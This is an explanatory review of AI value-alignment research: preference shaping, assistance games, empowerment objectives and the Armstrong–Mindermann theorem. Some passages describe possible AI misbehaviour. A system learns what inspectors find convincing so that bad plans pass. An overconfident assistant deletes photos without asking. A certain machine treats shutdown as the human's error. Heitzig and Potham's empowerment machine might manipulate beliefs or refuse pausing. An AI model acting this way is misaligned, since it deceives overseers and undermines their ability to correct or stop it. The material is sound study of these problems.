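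AI companies increasingly write values down in plain language, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude. Edelman and colleagues object to this as well, because a sentence can mean too many things. Suppose an assistant has been told to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It could supply the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas behind the questions, and any of these could count as helpful. People asked for their values also tend to offer slogans such as "Family Values", which may show whose side they are on rather than what they care about.

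Their alternative is a family of methods they call thick models of value. These restrict what can count as a value but leave open which values people hold, much as the rules of grammar limit how people form sentences but not what they say. One model might count something as a value only if it is part of living well, which would exclude mere means to other ends, such as acquiring wealth. Another might require a norm to have a basis in what a community really does, or require a new value to correct an omission in an old one.

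| Approach | Examples | Weaknesses, according to Edelman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Preference models | Learning from human feedback; feeds that maximise engagement | Treat addiction like any other preference; omit reasons; represent shared norms poorly |
| Values as text | Anthropic's constitution; OpenAI's Model Spec | Leave interpretation open; let in slogans; need constant patching |
| Thick models of value | Moral Graph Elicitation; models of reasoning about fair agreements | Mostly theoretical; few implementations; need several disciplines to work together |

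The paper's main example is Moral Graph Elicitation, which one of its contributors, Oliver Klingefjord, developed with others. A chatbot presents people with a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a response. Some participants began with answers like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". On reflection, they paid attention to whether the girl could consult mentors with more life experience, or connect the choice to her own faith and conscience. Participants then judge whether a person becomes wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation, and an algorithm uses these judgements to find the values that people collectively regard as wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did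 not win.

That is a good result for a contentious subject, but it measures whether people accept the procedure, not whether an assistant using the winning values would treat the girl better. Edelman and colleagues list as an open question whether such values can reliably guide an assistant. Their comparison is also uneven, because it sets the failures of two approaches already in use against the hoped-for benefits of a third. *Constructive Alignment* makes a related criticism, that the proposal describes what coherence between people's values and institutions should look like but gives no mechanism for producing it.

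Smart and colleagues would turn to anthropology. They draw on David Graeber, who described value as the way people represent the importance of their own actions to themselves, in forms their society recognises. On this view, researchers would have to study what respect, for instance, means in a particular community, because it isn't a universal quantity that a survey could measure the same way everywhere. The proposal is only an outline, and the study's own results suggest that engineers would struggle to apply it. Even its specialist annotators agreed just 53% of the time on whether a paper's account of values was thick or thin.

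### When the system changes what people want

Suppose two women who enjoy cooking from scratch each get a grocery assistant. The first assistant learns which recipes its user likes and orders the ingredients. The second keeps promoting ready meals, because the shop earns more from them, until its user rarely thinks about cooking. After a year, both women approve 95% of their orders. The assistants have done equally well if we judge them by how well they satisfy preferences.

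This is the central argument of *Constructive Alignment*. If an AI system helps to form people's preferences, we can't tell from a high rate of satisfaction whether it respects people or has shaped them to be easy to satisfy. Asking the second woman won't settle it, because she will answer from the preferences that the assistant helped to form. The argument applies even if the assistant isn't designed to manipulate people, since it requires only that what people see and do affects what they want. The paper cites a large body of psychology for this.

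To represent this, the paper treats preferences as part of the situation that the system's actions affect:

(x, θ, b) now, together with a and m → (x, θ, b) next

Here *x* is the state of the world, θ is the person's preferences, *b* is her beliefs, *a* is the system's action and *m* is how the interface presents that action. The preferences have layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. An ordinary reward function is not part of the situation being modelled, so the model leaves out changes in what the person wants.

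Once they do appear, one has to decide which changes are acceptable. Micah Carroll and colleagues, who developed the formal framework that the paper builds on, considered a cautious rule: the system may act only in ways that are at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might come to have. Doing nothing always satisfies the rule, so a system that followed it would probably often do nothing. *Constructive Alignment* instead has the system improve the person's estimated well-being within five limits, which it calls meta-preferences:

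1. It should not set her momentary wants, goals and values against one another.
2. She should endorse the result when she looks back on it.
3. It should not shift her preferences too far or too fast.
4. It should not add to the factual errors behind her preferences.
5. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The second limit is weak by itself, because a system could satisfy it by turning her into someone who approves of whatever it did. A lot therefore depends on the third. The paper measures influence as the distance *d* between her expected preferences with the system and her expected preferences under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. It then caps both the distance at any moment and the total over time:

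d(t) ≤ δ for every t, and d(0) + d(1) + … + d(T) ≤ B

The first cap is meant to limit the speed of change, but it limits the size of the gap instead, so it would allow a sudden jump to just under δ and forbid a slow drift to just over it. That is easy to repair, but choosing the baseline is harder. If she is addicted, comparing her with how she would be without the system protects the addiction. The paper acknowledges this, and also that once a model includes changing preferences, deciding what an aligned system should do requires further judgements about which changes are improvements.

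### Who decides which preferences are flaws

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, agree that preferences are the wrong target, but for a more radical reason. Their main objection is that human preferences, even coherent and locally legitimate ones, often lead societies into dysfunction, not that preferences describe values poorly. Where people regard bribery as an ordinary way to get things done, an assistant that followed local preferences would help them manage their bribes. Negotiated norms would not prevent this, because the negotiators might hold the same corrupt values.

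They would therefore train AI systems to meet a minimum standard that local preferences can't override. Competence is the objective, and factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness limit how a system may pursue it. Above that minimum, systems could adapt to local conventions and to a wide range of trade-offs between values.

Someone has to decide which preferences are flaws. Kazeev and Phan address this partly by giving each part of the floor an external standard. This works well for accuracy, because one can check a forecast against what happens, whether or not anybody liked it. It works less well for competence, because they say that the user's goal determines which outcome counts, and in the case of the cake her goal is itself in doubt. They also accept that assistants can't be perfectly honest and still find users, so they settle for a standard of honesty deliberately higher than that of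 the surrounding society. Under this standard, an assistant may draft a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a testimonial. In practice, the developer will usually decide how much higher the standard should be.

The other part of their answer is that the floor expresses what people aspire to when they reflect on the kind of AI they would want to encounter. But these aspirations are idealised preferences. On this point, the radical version keeps preferences and gives the reflective ones authority over the immediate ones. That position is old and respectable, but it is less of a break from modelling preferences than its proponents claim.

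Kazeev and Phan do identify a danger in any attempt to look past people's preferences. An assistant that optimises for outcomes will discover useful lies. For instance, exaggerating a runner's prospects may keep her training for a marathon. They therefore make honesty a constraint that no benefit can override. This rules out deceptive paternalism, but an assistant could still be paternalistic by refusing to order the cake, even if it explained exactly why.

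The charge also applies to thick models. In the abortion interviews, "as it says in the Bible" became a concern for the girl's relationship with her own faith and conscience. The interviewers might say this was the value beneath the slogan, but a believer who thinks scripture has authority over her conscience might say the method had replaced her value with a more liberal one.

One reply is that nobody can build a neutral system. *Constructive Alignment* points out that any design makes some actions easier and others harder, and that schools and public health campaigns shape preferences deliberately. This shows that some influence is unavoidable, but it doesn't justify any particular influence. A better reply is to let people see and dispute what the system has inferred about them, which Edelman and colleagues hope structured models will make possible. If the assistant tells the woman that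 it has treated her cake orders as impulses, instead of quietly no longer offering cake, she can say that it is wrong.

### Whether a richer idea of preference survives

A defender of preferences could accept most of these examples and still reject the conclusion. Besides preferring some products to others, people may prefer to act for certain reasons, to follow certain rules, or to want different things in the future. A model that included these preferences would capture far more than a record of purchases does, so perhaps the critics have shown only that the usual data are crude.

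This reply works well for temptation. Some economic models, which *Constructive Alignment* also mentions, let people rank menus as well as the things on them. Suppose the woman would rather open an app that offers only fruit than one that offers fruit and cake, although she knows she would choose the cake if it were there:

{fruit} ≻ {fruit, cake}

Someone who simply liked cake would have no reason to hide it from herself. Her ranking of the menus is evidence that she regards the cake as a temptation, so the claim that a preference ordering can't separate values from impulses is too strong. The evidence isn't conclusive, because she might be hiding the cake to please a disapproving husband, in which case her ranking would be a product of social pressure.

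The reply also covers incomparable options. A model can drop the single number and keep an incomplete ranking, which abandons utility functions but still represents preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* itself suggests several ways to represent such a ranking.

It partly answers the argument about AI systems that change what people want. If the woman who enjoyed cooking wanted her tastes to develop through her own experience and not through the shop's promotions, the assistant that converted her to ready meals frustrated one of her preferences, even though she liked the meals. But the assistant may have caused her to lose that preference too. One would then have to decide whether her earlier or later preferences have authority. Appealing to a further preference wouldn't settle this, because that preference would also be either an earlier or a later one.

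Edelman and colleagues anticipate the reply and argue that it depends on borrowed ideas. Some economists exclude choices made under the influence of addiction, and others ask what a person would choose with full information. They have to decide which conditions distort a choice and which information matters, and they can't do that from preferences alone. This is correct, but thick models also need standards from somewhere, and their advantage is that those standards are explicit.

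The reply becomes empty if the defender counts every possible reason as a preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example of a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. She may like apples more, or her utility function may assign 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases. The second explanation fits perfectly, but a similar one would have fitted anything else she bought, and it doesn't help predict what she will buy tomorrow. Likewise, one can always say that a woman who kept a costly promise must have preferred to keep it. If "preference" is used that broadly, the claim that AI should satisfy preferences no longer excludes anything its critics propose.

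Calling something a preference means something only if evidence could show that a person lacks it. The ranking of menus passes this test, because the woman might have turned out not to mind seeing the cake, but a preference that a modeller adds only to get the right answer fails it.

The two sides still disagree when both use the word "preference" carefully. Suppose a woman has promised to drive her neighbour to hospital but, on the morning, no longer wants to. If none of her other preferences favours going, an assistant that serves only her preferences should help her get out of it. An assistant that follows the norms of its role might remind her that the neighbour is relying on her. Someone who defends modelling preferences can include the neighbour's too, but then has to say how much they should count against the woman's, and neither person's preferences can settle that.

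## The view that AI can help people without a full model of their values

Some researchers accept that human values are complicated, but argue that a lot of useful help doesn't depend on the complicated parts. A removal firm, for example, can move a family's furniture without knowing whether they are leaving for a new job or because of a divorce. It needs two addresses, a date and a list of what is fragile. These researchers have made four proposals for AI systems: the system could learn only what the task requires, stay uncertain and ask, keep people's options open, or leave people out of its model.

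### Learning only what a task requires

Ambitious value learning tries to infer what a person values in general, well enough to judge situations that nobody has met before, while narrow value learning only tries to produce the behaviour people want in a limited domain. To show how hard ambitious value learning is, Christiano imagines a machine with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations. The machine has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considers even this problem wide open, because the table doesn't mark which of the person's actions are mistakes. The problem is manageable in a narrow enough domain, where people behave fairly rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He expects inferring goals can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing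 a city or running a company.

A narrow system that copies a person will do no better than she does. If it learns from her judgements of its work instead, it can surpass her, because people often recognise good work that they couldn't do themselves. Inferring her goal can work better than copying her even when the system only has to be competent. Suppose a cook makes an omelette half the time and a soufflé the other half, and a kitchen robot can only predict the steps of the omelette. If the robot copies her, it will attempt a soufflé half the time and fail, but if it infers that she is happy with either dish, it will make omelettes.

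A narrow grocery assistant would learn the woman's budget, her usual brands and the days she is at home. If the shop ran out of oat milk, it would ask her what to send instead. It could do all this without a model of what health means to her.

But domains don't stay narrow. Christiano points out that people will eventually want AI systems to make better decisions than human experts do, which brings back the problem of telling an expert's mistakes from her aims. Nor can an assistant leave its user's purposes entirely to her and just look after things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as money and free time, because these have to be traded against each other. If a buyer offers a woman 10% less than her house is worth for a sale this week, her assistant can't judge the offer without some idea of what she needs the money or the time for.

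An AI system without a full model of a person's values could ask her what she wants. But Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, note that questions interrupt people and can make an assistant tiresome to use. The system therefore needs some way to decide when a question is worth the interruption.

### Asking before acting

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) defines the assistance game on which Russell bases his proposal. In this game, a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The definition lists the possible situations, the actions open to each player, how each pair of actions changes the situation, and how probable each reward function is at the start. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the program watches a person who acts as if she were alone. In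 the assistance game, she has a reason to teach the robot and the robot has a reason to ask, because both gain when it learns what she wants.

Suppose an assistant could delete a woman's old photos to free up space on her phone. This is worth +10 if she no longer wants them and −20 if she does, and the assistant considers the two equally likely. A question costs 1, for the interruption, and reveals which is true. Its options are worth:

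- Delete the photos: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5
- Do nothing: 0
- Ask, and delete them only if she agrees: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 − 1 = 4

So the assistant asks, although nobody has programmed it to be polite. If *p* is the probability that she doesn't want the photos, deleting them is worth 30*p* − 20 and asking is worth 10*p* − 1, so asking is the best option when *p* is between 10% and 95%. Below 10% the assistant leaves the photos alone, and above 95% it deletes them without asking.

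The main objection is that the assistant acts without asking once it is more than 95% confident, and that confidence comes from its human model, which may be wrong. Suppose the model assumes that people who no longer want their old photos are three times as likely as others to delete any given picture. The woman deletes three pictures of parking receipts. The odds that she doesn't want her photos go from even to 27 to one, a probability of 96%. Deleting everything is now worth 8.9 and asking is worth 8.6, so the assistant deletes all her photos, including those of her children. Steinhardt and Evans's program made a similar error when it mistook Alice's procrastination for indifference.

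The objection also applies to switching the machine off. If the machine is already certain what a person wants, it will treat her attempt to switch it off as her mistake rather than as evidence of its own.

The assistant should defer somewhat less as it grows more confident, since nobody wants to approve the same oat milk order every week. But it will stop asking once it is confident enough, whether or not that confidence is justified. A designer could make it permanently reserve a tenth of its probability for the possibility that its human model is worthless, in which case it would be back to even odds. After the parking receipts, its confidence would then be 0.9 × 0.964 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 92%, and it would ask. But its confidence could never rise above 95%, where asking and acting are worth the same, so it would never have a clear reason to stop asking. A smaller reserve would make the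 assistant less tiresome, but also more dangerous. To choose the size of the reserve, the designer would have to guess how wrong the model might be.

Assistance games are also hard to solve. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), even after large improvements, computing exact solutions still takes too long for a robot to do while it is helping someone. The paper's method finds exact solutions when a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty, as the question about the photos does. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly. Its algorithms approach at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward that the best joint strategy in hindsight would have earned. The paper proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

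Engineers have nevertheless made these games much larger. Earlier experiments mostly used about ten possible reward functions or fewer, and simple goals such as collecting lemons. *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in a setting similar to Minecraft. This answers the complaint that assistance games only work for toy goals, but it doesn't help if the person's goal is not among those possibilities or if she has no settled reward function. Heitzig and Potham (2026) make the second point in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, where they criticise assistance games for requiring a true utility function that the machine can identify.

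### Keeping a person's options open

Heitzig and Potham are among the researchers who want machines to increase people's power to get what they want, whatever that is. The usual measure of this power is empowerment, which is how much a person's actions affect what happens next. If a woman is in a hall with four doors, each leading to a different room, she can choose among four outcomes, so her empowerment is two bits. If crates block two of the doors, it falls to one bit. If all four doors lead to the same corridor, it is zero, because her choice makes no difference. A robot that maximised her empowerment would move the crates without knowing which room she wanted.

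Du and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, used this idea to train assistants in simple environments. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, adapted it to more complicated ones. They measure effective empowerment, which depends on what the person actually tends to do rather than the most she could do. Their method has three steps:

1. Record the person's actions, the robot's actions and the situations that follow.
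2. Train networks to estimate how likely a later situation is, both with and without knowledge of the person's action.
3. Train the robot with a reward equal to the difference:

r = log P(later situation | now, her action) − log P(later situation | now)

If knowing her action makes the future much easier to predict, her action matters and the robot earns a high reward.

Myers and colleagues first tested the method in a grid where a simulated person has to reach a goal and an assistant can move blocks out of the way. With two blocks, their assistant did as well as the one from *AvE*, though it learned more slowly. With more blocks, their assistant did much better, and the *AvE* assistant did worse than one that moved at random.

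They then used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In a cramped kitchen, their assistant scored 91, compared with 39 for one that inferred the cook's reward function and 69 for one that acted at random. These figures are weaker evidence against inferring what people want than they look, because an assistant that does worse than random has probably been implemented badly, and a better version might have done well. The tests also involved no real people, since the cook was a program trained to imitate them.

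Myers and colleagues also proved a link between empowerment and getting what one wants:

√E ≤ (β / e) × J

Here *E* is the person's effective empowerment, *J* is her average reward, β is how rational she is and *e* is about 2.72. Raising her empowerment therefore raises the minimum possible value of her average reward. But the average covers reward functions spread evenly over every possible situation, including many that nobody would want. A robot could raise the average while making her own goal harder to reach. The proof also assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational and that the robot looks far enough ahead.

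Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to real programmers. Much of the code people type is routine, so their choices there have little effect on the finished program. The assistant should write the routine parts and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. To find those points, the researchers had a language model estimate the probability of each successive fragment of existing code. They trained the assistant on the longest passage whose combined probability stayed above a threshold. With a threshold of 80%, for instance, fragments with probabilities of 97%, 95% and 90% would pass, because their product is 83%. If the next fragment had a probability of 50%, the passage would end before it.

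Eighteen programmers tried the empowering assistant and an ordinary one limited to short suggestions, without knowing which was which. Fourteen said they would rather use the empowering one. The programmers accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the other's, and deleted less of what they had accepted from it. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

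The researchers say programmers preferred the assistant because it completes only what is obvious. This is doubtful because the version people tried had learned from passages with a threshold of only about 6%. It also made far fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and they were roughly half as long, so programmers may have liked being interrupted less. But in separate tests with a simulated programmer, the method also beat versions limited to even shorter suggestions, so brevity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

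*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, gives another reason to take empowerment seriously. It found that severe forms of potential disempowerment were rare but, given how many people use assistants, likely to occur thousands of times a day. It warns that training for short-term satisfaction may encourage behaviour that weakens people's control over their lives in the long run.

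Empowering one person can still take power from another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, an assistant and a bystander in small grids with movable boxes. They trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer and pursue the user's goal. They then counted the grids in which the bystander had less control than with an assistant that acted at random.

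| What the assistant could do | Bystander lost control: maximising the user's empowerment | Bystander lost control: inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Only the last two rows show a clear difference between the assistants. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant pursuing a goal froze the bystander because his movements got in its way. The other assistant calculated the user's empowerment assuming that the bystander moved at random, so its calculation already allowed for this interference. If that is right, its restraint came from a crude assumption about the bystander rather than concern for him.

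In a further test, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. This often gave the bystander more control, but the user reached fewer goals. Someone then has to decide how much each person's empowerment should count.

Heitzig and Potham build such a decision into their objective. They define a person's power by the goals she can reach:

I = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + … + Cₙ²)

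Each *C* is the probability that she would reach one possible goal if she pursued it, discounted for delay. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to goals she can reach reliably. Two goals she is certain to reach give her one bit of power, while four goals she has a 50% chance each of reaching give her none. When the objective combines several people's power, an increase counts for more if it goes to someone with little power. Heitzig and Potham argue that a machine with this objective would tend to follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes.

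They support this with analyses of simplified situations and, in their earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), a learning experiment in a grid world. That paper also reports that such a machine might manipulate people's beliefs and might sometimes refuse to be paused. The paper says it is unclear whether this is undesirable, since the machine would do it only when it increased people's total power.

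### Someone who wants fewer options

Many of the things people care about most reduce their options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child and can then go on far fewer kinds of holiday. An assistant that maximised the couple's options might try to stop them from having the child.

A woman who would rather open a grocery app with no cake in it is a simple test case. If the app offers only fruit, her choice of what to eat carries no information, so her empowerment is zero. If it offers fruit and cake, her effective empowerment is close to zero if she always gives in and a full bit if she gives in half the time. By this measure, if only that evening counts, the assistant should put the cake back despite her preference, and it would score highest if she kept giving in half the time.

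Heitzig and Potham's measure does better because it can include her weakness. Count two goals, eating cake tonight and not eating it, and suppose that with cake on offer she manages to resist one time in five. Ignoring delay, her power is:

- Cake on offer: log₂(1² + 0.2²) = 0.06 bits
- No cake on offer: log₂(1² + 0²) = 0 bits
- A switch, set each morning, that hides the cake until the next day: log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit

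The measure strongly favours the switch. This is a good answer, and a system built only to satisfy her latest request might well miss it. An assistant can increase someone's power by helping her restrict her own later choices.

But at eleven at night, after she has hidden the cake, the same calculation gives the assistant a slight reason to undo what she did, because putting the cake back would raise her power from 0 to 0.06 bits for the rest of the evening. The measure is designed to count both goals equally so that nobody has to know which one she has, which means it can't account for her wanting the switch to hold. The couple's case is harder, because no switch lets them have a child and also keep every option they had before.

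### Leaving people out of the model

All these systems learn something about people. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant, who worked at the AI company DeepMind and the research institute MIRI, argue that this knowledge is itself dangerous. They call for more work on systems that don't need it.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is an advanced AI system that designs a city's public transport. Inspectors test it on invented cities, and the plans look good. How much this shows about the plans' quality depends on what the system knows about inspectors. Suppose half of the plans it might produce are good, and that good plans always pass. If bad plans pass one time in ten, a plan that passes has a 91% chance of being good. If the system has learned what inspectors find convincing, its bad plans might pass eight times in ten, and that chance falls to 56%. Kumar and Garrabrant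 compare this with a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers. Her mark is better evidence that she can pass exams than that she knows the subject.

They also worry about programming errors. A bug in a system that solves puzzles is likely to make it do something useless. But if a system contains an accurate description of what people value, a bug that reverses the sign will make it pursue what they most want to avoid. A good model of human psychology also makes it easier to manipulate people or hide things from them, because it shows which mistakes they are likely to make. And a detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer.

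Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that a system could prove theorems or design precise manufacturing methods without modelling people. Some safety techniques, such as limiting a system's side effects or isolating it, don't need human models either. But Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it is hard to use such abilities to improve people's lives. For example, somebody would have to specify "a good transport system" without mentioning the people it is meant to carry. It is also hard to avoid giving a system any information about people, since even a set of puzzles contains some information about whoever designed it.

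The proposal to keep AI systems ignorant of people would also limit oversight. When people monitor how a system reasons and correct what they dislike, the system learns about them from the corrections. Keeping it ignorant would therefore mean giving up this supervision, which might prevent more harm than the ignorance does.

The proposal is hard to apply to chatbots, because they learn a great deal about people from the human writing they are trained on. Kumar and Garrabrant anticipated this problem and suggested training systems in computer-generated worlds instead. Their argument remains useful for specialised systems. For example, a program that searches for new battery materials has no obvious need for information about what its inspectors find persuasive.

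### What the proposals still assume about people

All four proposals still depend on some model of people. Even if a battery program has no such model, its designers and inspectors need one. The designers have to decide what people need from a battery, and the inspectors have to know how they themselves might be fooled.

Narrow value learning assumes that a simple account of people's errors is good enough within its domain, and that people answer questions sensibly. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning assumes more, because it requires the person to have a reward function and the robot to have a model of her for interpreting her actions and answers. If that model is wrong, the error carries over into the robot's estimate of what she wants.

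Empowerment methods need no reward function, but they still need a model of the human. Heitzig and Potham say that their machine needs a model of how people behave given their goals, and the result in the cake example depended on the guess that she resists one time in five. Ellis and colleagues rely on a language model's predictions of what a programmer will type. The method of Myers and colleagues does not require anyone to write down a human model, and they say it needs none, but its networks learn how a particular person's actions affect the future, which depends on her habits as well as her abilities. If she never uses a door because she wrongly believes it is locked, the robot has little reason to move the crates in front of it.

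## Whether wants can be told apart from mistakes

A woman who never uses a door may have no interest in it or may wrongly think it is locked. To test whether enough data and computing power would show which is true, Christiano imagines a machine with unlimited computing power and a complete table of a person's behaviour. He calls the machine's task, working out what the person wants, the easy goal inference problem.

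Such a table would show that the woman will order cake next Tuesday at eleven, what she would say about it at breakfast, and what she would order after reading an article about diabetes. But if the grocery assistant used the table to order whatever she would have ordered, it would order the cake even if that were a mistake.

Engineers usually improve a model by comparing its predictions with what happens, but that can't help here because the table's predictions are already all correct. Christiano concludes that the account of a person's errors is the main part of the problem, since it determines which of her actions a system should imitate and which it should improve on. He doubts it would be easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. Progress in cognitive science might supply such an account, but he thinks it is more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined.

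### Four explanations of the same orders

Armstrong and Mindermann proved a theorem that shows why the table isn't enough. Write *R* for a person's reward function, *p* for her planner and π for her behaviour in every possible situation. Her behaviour is the planner applied to the reward function:

p(R) = π

An observer who knows the behaviour π perfectly still has one equation with two unknowns, the reward function *R* and the planner *p* that turns *R* into π. Similarly, if two numbers add up to ten, the first can be any number as long as the second can be chosen to match. The theorem is that for any π and any *R*, there is a *p* that turns *R* into π. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that ignores *R* and always produces π.

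Suppose the woman with the grocery app chooses between salad and cake twice a day, at lunch and at night. She always has salad at lunch and cake at night. The table gives four explanations, with the reward that each assigns to the possible orders.

| Explanation | Salad at lunch | Cake at lunch | Salad at night | Cake at night | Her planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Salad at lunch and cake at night, whatever the rewards |
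| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Takes the option with the highest reward |
| Sign-flipped | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Takes the option with the lowest reward |
| Wants health, weak at night | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward at lunch, and cake at night regardless |

In the first explanation, she wants nothing and follows a routine. In the second, she wants exactly what she orders at the moment she orders it. In the third, she always does the opposite of what she wants. Most people would prefer the fourth explanation.

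All four explanations predict that she will always order salad at lunch and cake at night, so none of her future orders could be evidence for one over another. But an assistant that tried to maximise her reward would act differently under each. If she is indifferent, it has no reason to order one thing rather than another. If she is greedy, it repeats her usual orders. If the sign-flipped explanation is right, it sends cake at lunch and salad at night, and if the last one is right, it sends salad both times. A fifth possible explanation is that she loves cake and eats salad at lunch only to impress her colleagues, in which case the assistant should send cake both times.

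The greedy explanation is hard to refute, even though the woman does other things that show she cares about her health. In an interview with Filan (2020), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah considered someone who eats cake but puts on a seat belt. A program that assumed she acted perfectly could infer that she objects to dying in a violent accident but not to dying from the effects of eating cake. Making a person's wants more specific can explain away almost any inconsistency like this. Filan objected that a person can care about living a long time and still eat some cake. He is right, so the fourth explanation isn't obviously the true one either.

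Asking a person what she wants doesn't avoid the problem, because answering a question is also behaviour. An indifferent planner could say "I want to eat less sugar" as part of its routine. Nobody would take that explanation seriously, but rejecting it requires assuming that people usually mean what they say.

Researchers already knew of two less troubling ways in which behaviour fails to determine a reward function. The first is harmless, because doubling every reward doesn't change which option is best. The second can be resolved with more observation. If the shop sold only cake at night, the woman's orders wouldn't show whether she would rather have salad, but an observer could find out by watching her in a shop that sold both. The ambiguity in the theorem remains no matter how many shops the observer watches her in. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) deals with a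 related problem. Behaviour can also fail to show how an agent believes the world works, and therefore what it would do in circumstances unlike those where it has been observed.

### How much an assistant could lose

Regret is how much worse a policy scores on the person's true reward function than the best available policy. Suppose the right order at each meal is worth 5 points more than the wrong one, so the highest possible regret over a day's two meals is 10. An assistant that always sends salad has a regret of 0 if the woman wants salad at both meals and 10 if she wants cake at both. An assistant that tosses a coin at each meal has an expected regret of 5 whatever she wants.

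No policy guarantees less than 5. To see why, take any policy and consider two women who want opposite things at both meals. Whenever the assistant sends what one of them wants, it sends what the other doesn't want. Its regrets for the two women therefore add up to 10, and at least one of them is 5 or more. The general form of the bound, for an assistant's policy *a*, is

max over R of Reg(a, R) ≥ ½ × (max over a′ and R of Reg(a′, R))

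The left side is the most this policy could lose, and the right side is half the most any policy could lose.

Everitt and colleagues had proved the bound in 2017 for agents that receive a corrupted reward signal. One reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's draft saw little new in applying it to preferences and advised them to emphasise their argument about simplicity more. The bound also applies to an assistant that knows nothing about how people pursue what they want. In practice designers always know something, so the more interesting question is how little they need to assume.

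### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. The first three explanations of the woman's orders look contrived, so one would expect them to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they win. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out in full, and their argument runs as follows:

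1. Take any explanation of the woman's behaviour, including the right one. Applying its planner to its reward function yields her behaviour. A program for the explanation therefore becomes a program for her behaviour with a short addition, and no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for her behaviour.
2. A program for her behaviour becomes one of the first three explanations with another short addition. For the greedy one, the addition is "reward 1 if this is what she would do and 0 if not, then pick the highest".
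3. So the first three explanations are all about as short as an explanation can be.
4. Any explanation can also be turned into a sign-flipped twin by putting one minus sign in front of the reward function and another inside the planner. The twin is about the same length and recommends the worst possible actions.
5. The right explanation is probably a good deal longer than the first three.

The last step relies on the fact that a reasonable explanation has to contain information about mistakes. In the first two explanations the woman never makes a mistake, and in the third she always does, so each needs only a few symbols to describe her mistakes. An explanation in which she is weak at night has to specify when the weakness begins, whether it extends to crisps, and whether eating cake on her birthday counts as weakness. Armstrong and Mindermann's own example is anchoring. In one experiment,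 the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what these people wanted would need to include the size of the effect for each product.

A program that weights explanations by simplicity typically halves an explanation's starting probability for every extra bit of length. If the reasonable explanation is 20 bits longer than the greedy one, it starts about a million times less likely. Both explanations predict the same orders, so seeing more orders never changes the ratio between their probabilities.

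Armstrong and Mindermann also consider several repairs. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, because the indifferent explanation takes hardly any longer to run than the behaviour itself. Limiting only the planner's complexity doesn't help either, because the greedy planner is already as simple as possible. Limiting only the reward function's complexity favours the indifferent explanation, whose rewards are all zero. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three explanations, but it allows mixtures of them, such as a woman who is indifferent at lunch and greedy at night.

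The argument is weaker than the theorem, for two reasons. First, a program's length depends on the language it is written in, and someone could invent a language in which the right explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as flipping a sign take little space, but how to define a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem. Second, they state the last step only as a conjecture. They support it partly by observing that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without success. The same reviewer thought the draft gave too little support for this step, but Armstrong and Mindermann's reply persuaded the reviewer to raise the paper's score.

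### Whether the argument would also rule out physics

Critics have replied that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, which play much the same roles as the planner and reward function in the theorem. One could explain everything that has happened with an empty universe as the initial condition and a single law that lists every event in order. Most scientists trust Occam's razor to exclude such a law, but if it can't exclude the greedy explanation of the woman's orders, it presumably can't exclude that law either.

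*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a short follow-up to the theorem, explains why the two cases differ. It describes a theory in which angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could tell this theory from general relativity, but an engineer who believed it would build the same satellite. Two explanations of a person's behaviour can also make identical predictions, but an AI system that relies on one will act differently from a system that relies on the other.

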